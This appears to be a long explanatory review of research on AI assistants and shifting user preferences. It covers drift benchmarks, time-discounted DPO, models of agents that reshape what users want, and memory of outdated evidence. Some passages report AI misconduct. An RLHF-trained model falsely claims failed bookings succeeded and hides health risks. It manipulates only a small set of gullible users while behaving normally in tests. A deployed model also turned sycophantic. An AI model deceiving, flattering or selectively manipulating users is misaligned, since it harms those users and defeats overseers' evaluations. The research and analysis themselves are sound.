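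The tendency to choose the old preference is less consistent, and it differs sharply depending on which of three language models generated the histories and questions. On questions generated by OpenAI's o3, 38.2% of errors chose the old preference, compared with 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash's. The latter two figures are almost exactly what evenly spread errors would produce, and those two sets make up about three-quarters of the benchmark. The share rose to 49.7% when Li and colleagues reworded the conversations to express preferences more plainly, and to 58.8% when they made them more oblique, but these tests used only o3's questions. Models clearly favour the old preference in the histories o3 generated, but the benchmark does not show that they do so in general.

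### Remembering a preference and updating it

A smaller experiment gives better evidence. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and used the program's records to find the relevant conversations in each history: those that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. Their combined median length was 5,300 tokens, compared with 117,000 for the full histories. If models fail because they cannot find the evidence in a long history, they should do better when they read only these conversations. In a third version, the researchers added one sentence in which the user states the new preference.

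| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help either model, but the added sentence raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what the user wants now are separate abilities. A model could recall everything the restaurant owner said in September and still choose the wrong reply in December if it has not worked out what the events in between imply.

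To check whether the sentence helped only because it used the same words as the correct answer, the researchers paraphrased it without naming the new preference, which was possible for 195 of the questions. GPT-6 Astra still gained 16.9 points. It gained nothing when an irrelevant sentence was put in the same place. In that sentence, the user mentions the event and then says they have cleared out their email inbox. The results for Gemini 4 Argon are less clear. It gained 6.7 points from the paraphrase and 4.6 from the inbox sentence, and with so few questions this difference could be chance. Mentioning the event again may have been enough to draw the model's attention to it.

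GPT-6 Astra answered 51% of the questions incorrectly even when the user stated the new preference and the model didn't have to infer it. Nearly half of those wrong answers matched the old preference.

Three annotators answered 60 questions to check the benchmark's answer key. They read the old preference and the user's messages about the life event, then chose which of the five options now described the user. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 52 questions (86.7%). On the other eight, a model could reasonably give an answer that is scored as wrong. But ambiguity does not explain the low scores, because the 25 models averaged only 29.9% on the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the benchmark. The annotators had an easier task than the models, since they knew which preference to think about and which conversation mattered.

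On those 42 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2%. So some current models can infer many of the clearer changes, even from a long history.

A language model wrote all of HorizonBench's conversations, and real people may give more or fewer hints about what they want. *AlpsBench* (2026) uses real conversations between people and language models and also found that models have difficulty with preference drift. The problem therefore occurs with real users too, but this does not confirm the size of HorizonBench's effects.

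### Why searching the history did not help

Assistants with long histories often search them and read only the results. Li and colleagues tested this with five models on the 2,484 questions about changed preferences, using four methods that each selected ten turns. One method ranked turns by the words they shared with the question, two ranked them by similarity of meaning, and the fourth took the most recent turns. Every model was less accurate with each of these methods than with the full history. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%.

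The word search included the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have included it for 22.1%. A message about a new job or a diagnosis does not mention how the user likes to receive advice, so it does not match a search for messages about advice. Searches in AgingBench failed for a different reason, because too many entries resembled the right one.

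Taking notes did not help either. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote notes on the relevant conversations for the 200 questions, with instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for it. Answering from these notes, they scored 21.5% and 42.0%, well below their scores when they read the same conversations directly. Notes worked much better in AgingBench, where the user stated each new fact. If a model does not infer a change while writing its notes, it will probably leave out the details it would need to infer the change later. Mem0, a system that extracts memories as conversations arrive, scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1, about the same as that model with the full history. Other memory designs might do better, but they would have to infer the change at some point, because no message states it.

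### Acting on a change

Models can also notice a change and fail to act on it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In one, a user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day, then months later mentions that they broke a leg playing basketball. The models then answer three kinds of question. The first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes that they do and requests a maintenance plan for the bicycle. The third asks for a commuting plan for the week without mentioning the bicycle or the leg.

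Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine models tested, answering 55.2% of the questions correctly overall. The next best scored 31.3%. Gemini's results varied greatly with the kind of question. They also depended on whether the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives, or a different fact that affects it, such as the broken leg.

| Question | Remark about the same fact | Remark about a different fact |
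|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the current facts without mentioning them | 71% | 55% |

In the cycling example, the model may have the information that the user has stopped cycling and still recommend a cycle route. The memory system LightMem, running on the older GPT-4o mini, retrieved the new remark for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions, so search was not the main obstacle. Even with the remark, it failed on 56% of the direct questions and 99% of those that assumed the old fact.

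The low scores in the middle row are hard to interpret, because a user who says they ride every day may have recovered. Some of the expected inferences are also doubtful. In one scenario, the user has grown used to life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday.

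Assistants can still fail when the user states every change, if there are many changes. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned 125 tasks into conversations in which the user openly revises or withdraws parts of the request. In the hardest version, the user could replace each part up to five times and withdraw up to five further constraints, and never summarised the final request. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of the tasks when the user gave the final request in one message, but only 18.4% in the hardest version. The scores of all eight models fell by between 34 and 45 percentage points.

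Conversation length explains little of this. In one comparison, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a long conversation without revisions, and 0.469 for an equally long one with them. In a separate test on conversations of medium difficulty, giving the model a correct list of the current requirements raised its score from 0.367 to 0.549. This was still well below the single-message score, so old requirements seem to interfere even when the model is given the current ones. Few real users revise a request this often, but an assistant that keeps months of conversation in its context could accumulate as many outdated statements.

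### Preferences that shift during a task

A preference can also shift within a few minutes. *ACCORD* (2026) has agents shop or book travel for simulated users with four kinds of preferences. The user withholds some until the agent asks, and is flexible about others. Some are impossible to satisfy, so the user has to settle for something else. The rest do not exist at the start. For example, a runner may not know that some shoes contain carbon-fibre plates, and may want them only after the agent mentions a pair with them.

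Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of five models, but even with the better of two prompts, it satisfied every preference in only 29% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. As with chain accuracy in EvoArena, a single miss fails the whole task, and a shopping task has about five preferences.

With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores varied by kind of preference. In shopping, it scored 0.80 out of 1 for preferences that the user withheld, but only 0.23 for those that formed during the task. In travel, it scored 0.88 and 0.65 for the same two kinds, and 0.61 for preferences that were impossible to satisfy.

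The user formed the new preference only if the agent mentioned the relevant feature, and the agent sent only about two messages per shopping task, so the low shopping score does not mean that the agent missed a change. An agent that mentions more features will uncover more preferences, but it may also create some, and changing what users want raises separate problems.

### When the old preference should stay

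ACCORD's users often accept something that they would not normally choose. One wants strawberry protein powder and will take vanilla if strawberry is unavailable. The agent should buy the vanilla, but it would be wrong to record that the user now prefers vanilla. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, point out that a single remark can fit several explanations. A request for short summaries might reflect a new job, apply only to certain meetings, or be a sarcastic response to a long answer. These call for different treatment of the old preference:

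| What happened | Example | What to do with the old preference |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting change | A new chief executive who enjoyed Socratic questions now wants direct advice | Replace it |
| A temporary circumstance | A cyclist breaks a leg | Suspend it until the leg heals |
| A mood | An anxious student needs reassurance before advice | Keep it, but adjust this reply |
| An exception | A shopper accepts vanilla because strawberry is unavailable | Keep it |
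| A different setting | An engineer wants brevity in daily meetings and detail in design reviews | Keep both, each for its own setting |
| A newly formed preference | A runner discovers carbon-fibre plates | Add the new one, since there is nothing to replace |
| A misreading | A user sarcastically asks for even more detail | Keep it |

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, used language models to score Reddit posts by 1,667 people on 26 traits, values and attitudes, using three posts per person from different communities. About 74% of the variation in scores was between posts by the same person, and 26% was between people. If preferences vary in the same way, one message is weak evidence that a user's preferences have lastingly changed.

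*Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that the 74% includes measurement noise, so it is an upper limit on the effect of mood and setting. The noise may be considerable. Harry and colleagues scored every post by two methods, and the two scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, though the methods agreed much better on a post's overall profile (0.71). In a separate test, they found that three language models gave nearly the same reply whether the user's profile suggested panic or confidence. Models can therefore miss a passing state as well as a lasting change.

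An assistant that readily updates its view of a user's preferences will more often mistake other remarks for changes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests with simulated users, a memory that favoured the most recent evidence followed 85.7% of genuine changes, but it also mistook 41.2% of other remarks, such as sarcasm and typing errors, for changes. Their method, which learns to weigh a remark against the user's history and can ask the user when it is unsure, followed 83.5% of genuine changes and mistook 8.9% of other remarks for changes. They trained it on conversations from the same generator as the test, so it may do less well elsewhere.

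These rates matter because genuine changes are uncommon. If one apparent change in ten is real, which is close to the 8% of ratings that moved in the human study, about four in five updates made by the recency-based memory would be mistakes, compared with about half for the better method. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of conversations. But it suggests that developers should be cautious about training an assistant to do well on HorizonBench, where 59% of the questions concern a changed preference. The benchmark measures how often a model keeps an outdated preference, but not how often it assumes a change that never happened.

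## What goes wrong when training assumes that preferences stay fixed?

Assistants can miss a change that a user reveals in conversation, and developers can make a similar mistake during training. They collect people's judgements of a model's answers over months or years, then usually fit one fixed reward function to all of them. If preferences have changed in the meantime, the old judgements can cancel out the new ones. If the system can change what people want, training may also reward it for doing so.

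### Old votes count as much as new ones

Suppose two years ago developers showed 1,000 people a long answer, A, and a short one, B, and 80% preferred A. Today they ask another 1,000 people, and 80% prefer B. The pooled data contain 1,000 votes for each answer, so a model that weighs all votes equally learns that people have no overall preference, even though 80% preferred one answer each time.

Developers usually turn such votes into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, a) is the reward for answer a to prompt x, the probability that someone prefers a to a′ is

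P(a preferred to a′) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, a′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred, while an option whose reward is 1.39 higher has an 80% probability. In the example, A's reward used to be 1.39 higher than the other option's and is now 1.39 lower, but pooling the old and new votes gives an estimated difference of zero.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the votes, then train the language model to maximise

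E[ r(x, a) ] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is a copy of the model from before this stage. The KL term penalises differences between the two, and τ sets the size of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The policy that maximises the expression above multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

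r(x, a) = τ ln[ π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ] + a term that is the same for every answer to x.

The last term cancels out when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the votes, by minimising the sum over all comparisons of

−ln σ( τ ln[ π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ] − τ ln[ π(a′|x) / π_ref(a′|x) ] ),

where a is the answer that the person preferred.

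This loss does not take the date of a vote into account. DPO gives every pair equal weight, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. With the pooled votes, the loss is lowest when the odds of B against A stay where they were before training. Those odds would quadruple if training used only today's votes, with τ set to 1. Conservative DPO, a variant that assumes a certain share of the votes is wrong, doesn't help here because it does not identify the old votes as the misleading ones.

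### Discounting old votes

A simple remedy is to give old votes less weight. If a vote loses 5% of its weight each month, one from two years ago counts for 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29 of a new one. The estimated share of people who prefer A is then

(0.29 × 80% + 1 × 20%) / 1.29 ≈ 34%.

This estimate is closer to the true 20% than the pooled 50% is, but B's lead in reward is still half of what it should be. A steeper discount of 10% a month would lower the estimate to 24%.

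*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to DPO. Its method, non-stationary DPO, was first released in 2024 and multiplies the loss for each comparison by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is the time of the vote, T is the present and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The most recent votes have a weight of 1, and the method becomes ordinary DPO as γ approaches 1.

Experiments with non-stationary DPO used Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, and spread the votes over 100 time steps. In one experiment, two automatic reward models supplied the votes, and the second took over from the first partway through. When the switch came at step 81, only 20% of the votes were up to date. With the discount factor γ at 0.95, those votes carry about 65% of the total weight. Non-stationary DPO helped most when the switch came late and reversed most of the votes. It then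 predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods that ignore time. When the switch reversed 70% of the votes or fewer, both approaches were about equally accurate. They also performed equally well when preferences stayed fixed, so discounting older votes did little harm in that test.

Non-stationary DPO gave smaller gains when preferences changed gradually. Son and colleagues took survey questions on global issues and shifted the preferred answers step by step from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for the standard methods and 50% for guessing. Putting the time step in the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

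All the drift in these experiments was artificial, and in one set the researchers chose γ using the date of the change, which a developer rarely knows. The theory has a similar limitation because its recommended γ depends on the variation budget. For a simplified class of policies, Son and colleagues prove that the loss in reward shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of votes. Halving this bound on the loss takes 16 times as much data, while standard methods need four times as much when preferences are constant.

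Discounting also discards useful evidence. Like a constant step size, it limits how precise an estimate can become. With a steady supply of votes and a discount of 5% a month, the estimate can never be more precise than an equal-weight average of 39 months of votes. The discount applies to every old vote, including those about preferences that have not changed. People probably still prefer correct arithmetic, so old votes on that question are as useful as new ones. A topic that came up often two years ago and rarely since will have little influence on training.

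### When a changed answer is only noise

Discounting assumes that a difference between old and new votes reflects a change of mind, but people also give inconsistent answers when their views have not changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the scenarios came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. They changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often on difficult choices.

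The researchers trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. The models for the unstable group also tended to get worse over time after training. This is consistent with drifting preferences, but some of these people may have been answering partly at random.

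Other participants relied on fewer factors in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a model should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are better evidence. If the variation is pure noise, all the answers should count equally. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right, so they also need to ask people for their reasons.

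Later methods use more information than the date of a vote. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers a person's current preferences from a few recent examples, without retraining. The model also uses how long the person took to choose, which the paper proves can provide information missing from the choices. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies time decay within a single conversation by varying how strongly training ties the model to its earlier behaviour. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking people to judge an answer again later, because an immediate rating may record only immediate approval. For example, a person may rate bad financial advice highly when they receive it and change their rating after losing money.

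### When the agent changes the preferences

So far, preferences have changed for reasons unrelated to the agent. Now suppose a recommender shows a user one item a week. The user values an article at 5 and a short video clip at 2. But clips are habit-forming, and after one week of them the user values a clip at 8 and an article still at 5.

Over ten weeks, the user's ratings total 50 for articles and 74 for clips, which get 2 in the first week and 8 in each of the other nine. A recommender trained to maximise the user's weekly ratings will therefore learn to show clips. If clips were rated according to the user's original preferences in all ten weeks, their ratings would total only 20.

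Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a version of the MDP for such cases, the Dynamic Reward MDP:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S and A are the states and actions, as before. θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an outcome. Θ is the set of possible cognitive states, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The dynamics T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) give the probability that action a leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. In the example, showing a clip moves the user from θ_original to θ_changed.

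Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the best policy here can depend on which θ is used for scoring. Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach. Adding θ to the state, as theorists add time to handle other kinds of change, lets the agent take the user's preferences into account, but the ambiguity remains because someone still has to decide whether to score the clips by the original or the changed preferences.

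The researchers define influence by comparing an agent's policy with an inaction policy, under which the agent does nothing. A policy influences the person if their preferences develop differently than they would have under inaction. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. In the example, suppose that without the recommender the user would read an article every week and keep their original preferences. Maximising the weekly ratings then creates an incentive for influence, because the best policy is to show clips, which changes those preferences.

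### Eight ways to score the agent

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Notion | Preferences that score each week | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's preferences that week | Clips, 74 to 50 | Pays the agent to create tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user's preferences at the end | Clips, 80 to 50 | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
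| Initial reward | The user's preferences at the start | Articles, 50 to 20 | Can keep people as they were |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the user would have had without the agent | Articles, 50 to 20 | Gives no credit for helping people improve on these preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's preferences that week, but the agent must leave their natural development unchanged | Articles | May leave the agent little to do |
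| Myopic reward | The user's current preferences, looking only one week ahead | Articles, 5 to 2 | Allows influence that pays off at once, and prevents planning |
| Privileged reward | Preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to decide which preferences are correct |
| ParetoUD | All preferences the user could come to have, none of which may rate the agent worse than inaction | Articles | Often allows only inaction |

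Six of the eight can recommend articles here, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the same numbers can describe a case where many people would want the agent to choose the second option. Suppose that option is a language lesson instead of a clip. A beginner finds lessons dull and values them at 2, then after a week starts to enjoy them and values them at 8. A rule that uses only these numbers must treat both cases alike, so it will either allow the clips or forbid the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by giving one of their examples a different story.

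Each notion also has its own weaknesses. Initial reward, for example, gives the agent no incentive to change the preferences used to score it. But if the user already has a clip habit when training starts, the agent will show clips forever and may restore the habit if the user loses it. This is called "reward lock-in". Retraining on fresh ratings may not help, because by then the user may sincerely ask for more clips.

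Maximising initial reward can also push people away from their original preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. An agent that maximises his initial reward will encourage him to become one. Once he does, he hates it, but the agent keeps encouraging him because it still judges outcomes by his original preferences. Natural shifts reward has the same flaw, since without the agent Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet. So does privileged reward if the designer considers his ambition correct.

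The paper proposes ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, the agent picks one that cannot be improved under one reward function without doing worse under another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, but it rules out any policy that scores below inaction under even one reward function. Showing a single clip lowers the ten-week total from 50 to 47 under the original preferences, so the agent cannot show any. The same test would also rule out the language lessons.

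The examples prove that each of the eight notions can fail, but they don't prove that every possible notion must fail. Carroll and colleagues mention that letting people rate the change itself, as well as the outcomes, would add information. The language student could then approve of learning to enjoy lessons, and the reader could object to a clip habit. Developers would still have to decide what to do if the reader later changed their mind about the objection.

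### How far ahead the agent plans

In the clip example, the option that earns more reward depends on the planning horizon, which is the number of future steps counted in training. Over one week, articles earn 5 and clips earn 2. Over two weeks, both earn 10, and over three weeks, clips earn 18 and articles earn 15. A longer horizon gives the agent time to make up for the reward it loses at first by changing the user's preferences.

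Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two possible reward functions, where one action permanently switches the person from the first to the second. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without it (8 versus 5 in the example), then real-time reward creates an incentive to make the switch once the horizon is long enough. A longer horizon also lets the agent learn slower forms of influence, because an agent trained with a five-step horizon cannot discover a ten-step strategy.

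A short horizon is not always safer, though. Suppose a misleading headline earns a reward of 6 this week, but the user then trusts the service less and values everything on it at 3. An agent that plans for one week will choose the headline over an honest article worth 5. An agent that plans for ten weeks would choose honest articles, because they earn a total of 50 and the headline leads to only 33. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

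Lengthening the horizon therefore discourages influence that users come to resent, but it can encourage influence they come to like. Users come to like habit-forming clips, so a developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may get more of these clips instead.

### Should present or earlier preferences count?

Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food.

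The case for obeying her is that the decision is hers, since she will eat the meal. Her first request may have been a mistake or may no longer suit her life, and an assistant that enforced it would give her past self authority over her present one. The same policy could do real harm to a user who wants to abandon bad ideas. In another example from the paper, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that protected those preferences would encourage the patterns, when he might otherwise have come to question them.

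The argument for following Alice's earlier request is that she made it because she expected to be tempted, so it would be pointless if the assistant gave way whenever she was. The assistant may also have caused her present preference. For example, it may have learned in training that soothing her worries about health earned better ratings than reminding her of them. She may now be sincerely happy with her diet, but using that happiness as evidence of good service would credit the assistant for changing her standards.

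A possible compromise is to use a person's considered preferences, meaning those they would hold after informed reflection. However, somebody has to judge what counts as reflection, and that is hard. In the kidney study, a person's choices could become simpler in the same way through careful thought or through fatigue.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing what the assistant should do when Alice asks for fast food with what its developers should reward in training. The assistant could remind her of the rule and then follow her decision, while its developers avoid using her later satisfaction as a training signal. This respects her present choice without rewarding the assistant for changing her mind. But the developers lose some useful feedback, and the approach does not help when a user's preferences shift without an explicit request. The argument for following present preferences is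 also much stronger if they changed because of something like a new job or a conversation with a doctor than if the agent changed them. To tell these cases apart, developers need evidence of what the user would have wanted without the agent.

### Evidence from recommenders

Experiments can supply some of that evidence by randomly changing what people see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active US users of X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration.

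This is good evidence that a recommender can change what people think, because the assignment was random and the researchers asked about political attitudes directly. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, reports strong effects on opinions about current issues but none on which party people said they supported.

The influence was also hard to undo. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. This may help explain why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects. People could have changed long before those experiments began, and turning the algorithm off tests whether its influence can be reversed.

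A second experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), used a browser extension to reorder participants' feeds so that some saw more posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and others saw fewer. This altered affective polarisation, which is how warmly or coldly people feel towards the other party. Both experiments show preferences or attitudes changing, but they are not evidence that recommenders have an incentive to change them, because neither shows that a recommender chose posts for that effect.

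Lasting changes in behaviour can also occur without a change in preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed. Among users selected for the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Usage stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

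Luo and colleagues think that many people already liked celebrity videos before the campaign, and that the recommender had not detected this because it rarely showed them such videos. Like the delivery robot's trial of the detour, the campaign provided evidence that the usual policy would never have collected. The study's data on what the platform showed before and after the campaign fit this account. But the experiment randomised only who received the campaign, not whether the recommender learned from their response, so some of the lasting effect could still come from the campaign changing people's tastes.

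Users may also resist influence, which makes clicks harder to interpret. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which people click less often when their opinions have moved too far from where they started, which limits the drift. A recommender might treat the drop in clicks as a loss of interest in a topic when the user is trying to protect their original views. The model assumes that recommendations shift opinions, so it provides no evidence that they do.

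### Training on users' approval

For language models, the best evidence comes from training on user approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one task, a user asks the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error. The user cannot see the error and tends to give a bad rating when the assistant mentions it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of travelling.

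This user still wants a ticket, so their preferences have not changed. They rate the false report well only because they do not know it is false. In another task, which comes closer to preference influence, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and will rate the conversation better if they try it and enjoy it. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic, and the result shows a change in what simulated users chose, not in what real people want.

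The harm can also be confined to a few people. In a therapy task, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning they would reward the assistant for encouraging their bad habits. Their descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to recognise these users and behave normally with almost everyone else, so a test on typical users could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) also often showed little increase. Adding safety examples to the training data had a limited effect, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

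OpenAI ran into a milder form of this problem in a real product. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

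According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated from this episode.

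OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Like the new reward, the trial measured whether people liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please them would do well in it.

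This is evidence that a deployed model became better at winning approval in ways its developer did not intend, but it does not show that users' preferences changed. OpenAI published no comparison of what users wanted before and after the update, and most people had the new version for only a few days.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery people tire of or advice they come to regret, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. It would not help with a user who gradually comes to depend on an agreeable assistant and remains satisfied. To detect this dependence, OpenAI would have to compare such users with similar people randomly given a less agreeable version, and ask both groups about more than their satisfaction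 with ChatGPT.

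## Can an agent adapt through its context and memory alone?

Training a model on users' reactions can change it in ways its developers did not intend. Developers can instead leave the weights unchanged and let the agent adapt by reading a record of what has happened so far. A person can then inspect that record and delete bad entries.

### How a fixed model learns from what it reads

If a language model with frozen weights controlled the delivery robot, a record of several blocked trips in its context might lead it to choose the detour. It could do this because training had given it a general way to use a record of trips to choose a route.

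Run and Ding call this in-context reinforcement learning when a model with fixed weights uses the results in its context to improve its later actions. They describe the ideal version as Bayesian inference. Let ξ be a possible task, such as "the corridor is open on 60% of trips". After the agent reads the context C, its belief in each task should be

p(ξ | C) ∝ p(ξ) × Π p_ξ(o′, r | o, a).

p(ξ) is the prior probability of task ξ. The product covers every recorded step, in which the agent took action a after observation o, then received observation o′ and reward r. A model doesn't have to calculate these probabilities explicitly, but it must do something with the same effect.

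Suppose the corridor is open on either 90% or 60% of trips, and both rates seem equally likely at first. If three of the next five trips are blocked, the results are 28 times as likely under the lower rate, so belief in that rate rises from 50% to 97%. To check whether a real model learns this way, researchers can give it the same observation with two different histories. Its choice should change to suit the task described in each history.

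Run and Ding trace the idea to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to learn. In 2016, RL² and similar methods trained recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, on many different tasks. The networks learned to store information about a new task in that state instead of in their weights. Algorithm distillation, from 2023, trains a model on records of another algorithm learning, from its early mistakes to its later successes. To predict the next action in such a record, the model has to reproduce the improvement.

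Language agents do something similar with text. Reflexion writes down lessons from earlier attempts, and Voyager saves working code as skills it can reuse. Run and Ding count such agents as examples only if feedback changes their later decisions. Many papers on language agents do not show that it does, because they lack basic comparisons such as a run without memory.

### When more history misleads

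In a constant environment, every extra trip in the context is further evidence about the same corridor. But if the context also includes 50 trips from before the builders came, with the corridor open on 45 and blocked on five, an agent that treats all 55 trips as evidence about one unchanging corridor will consider the 90% rate about 2,900 times as likely as the 60% rate. With only the last five trips, it would have been 97% sure of the 60% rate. The agent would need about 36 trips after the change for the new evidence to balance the old, and twice as many if it had started with 100 old trips.

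Run and Ding's central point is that after a change, an agent must judge which evidence still holds as well as what that evidence implies. They define the value of an item c in the context as

ν(c) = E[ Q(s, a | C) − Q(s, a | C without c) ],

where Q is the total reward the agent can expect from its current situation. An item is harmful if ν is negative. Age alone does not settle the matter, because old conditions can return. Nor does past success, because a route that earned the highest score before a change may now be the worst one. The definition is useful in experiments, where researchers can remove an item and measure the difference. A deployed agent cannot calculate ν directly, because it does not know what Q is after the change.

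Models may not learn this judgement from ordinary training data. If the task stays constant within every training example, a model learns that old evidence stays reliable. Run and Ding recommend examples that mix evidence from before and after a change, where the action that used to work is no longer correct. They doubt that larger models and datasets will reliably produce this judgement without such examples.

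### How each operation on memory fails

Each decision about what goes into the agent's limited context can help it adapt or can supply it with outdated evidence.

| Operation | What it decides | How it can fail after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Which events to save | It saves a conclusion without the date or circumstances |
| Retrieve | Which notes enter the context | It finds a similar note from before the change |
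| Compress | What a summary keeps | It drops the one event that revealed the change |
| Discount | How much each item affects the choice | Many old successes outweigh a few new failures |
| Forget | What to remove | It deletes a note that would apply again when old conditions return |
| Isolate | Which notes to keep apart, by the conditions they apply to | It treats several different conditions as the same one |

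An agent can retrieve the right note and still give it too little weight. In the STALE tests, the memory system LightMem often retrieved a user's latest remark, but the model still answered as if nothing had changed. An ordinary language model discounts information inside its network, so an operator has no simple setting to control how much. Run and Ding consider written lessons especially risky because they condense many observations into short advice. A lesson such as "This tool creates public repositories" sounds just as authoritative after the tool changes.

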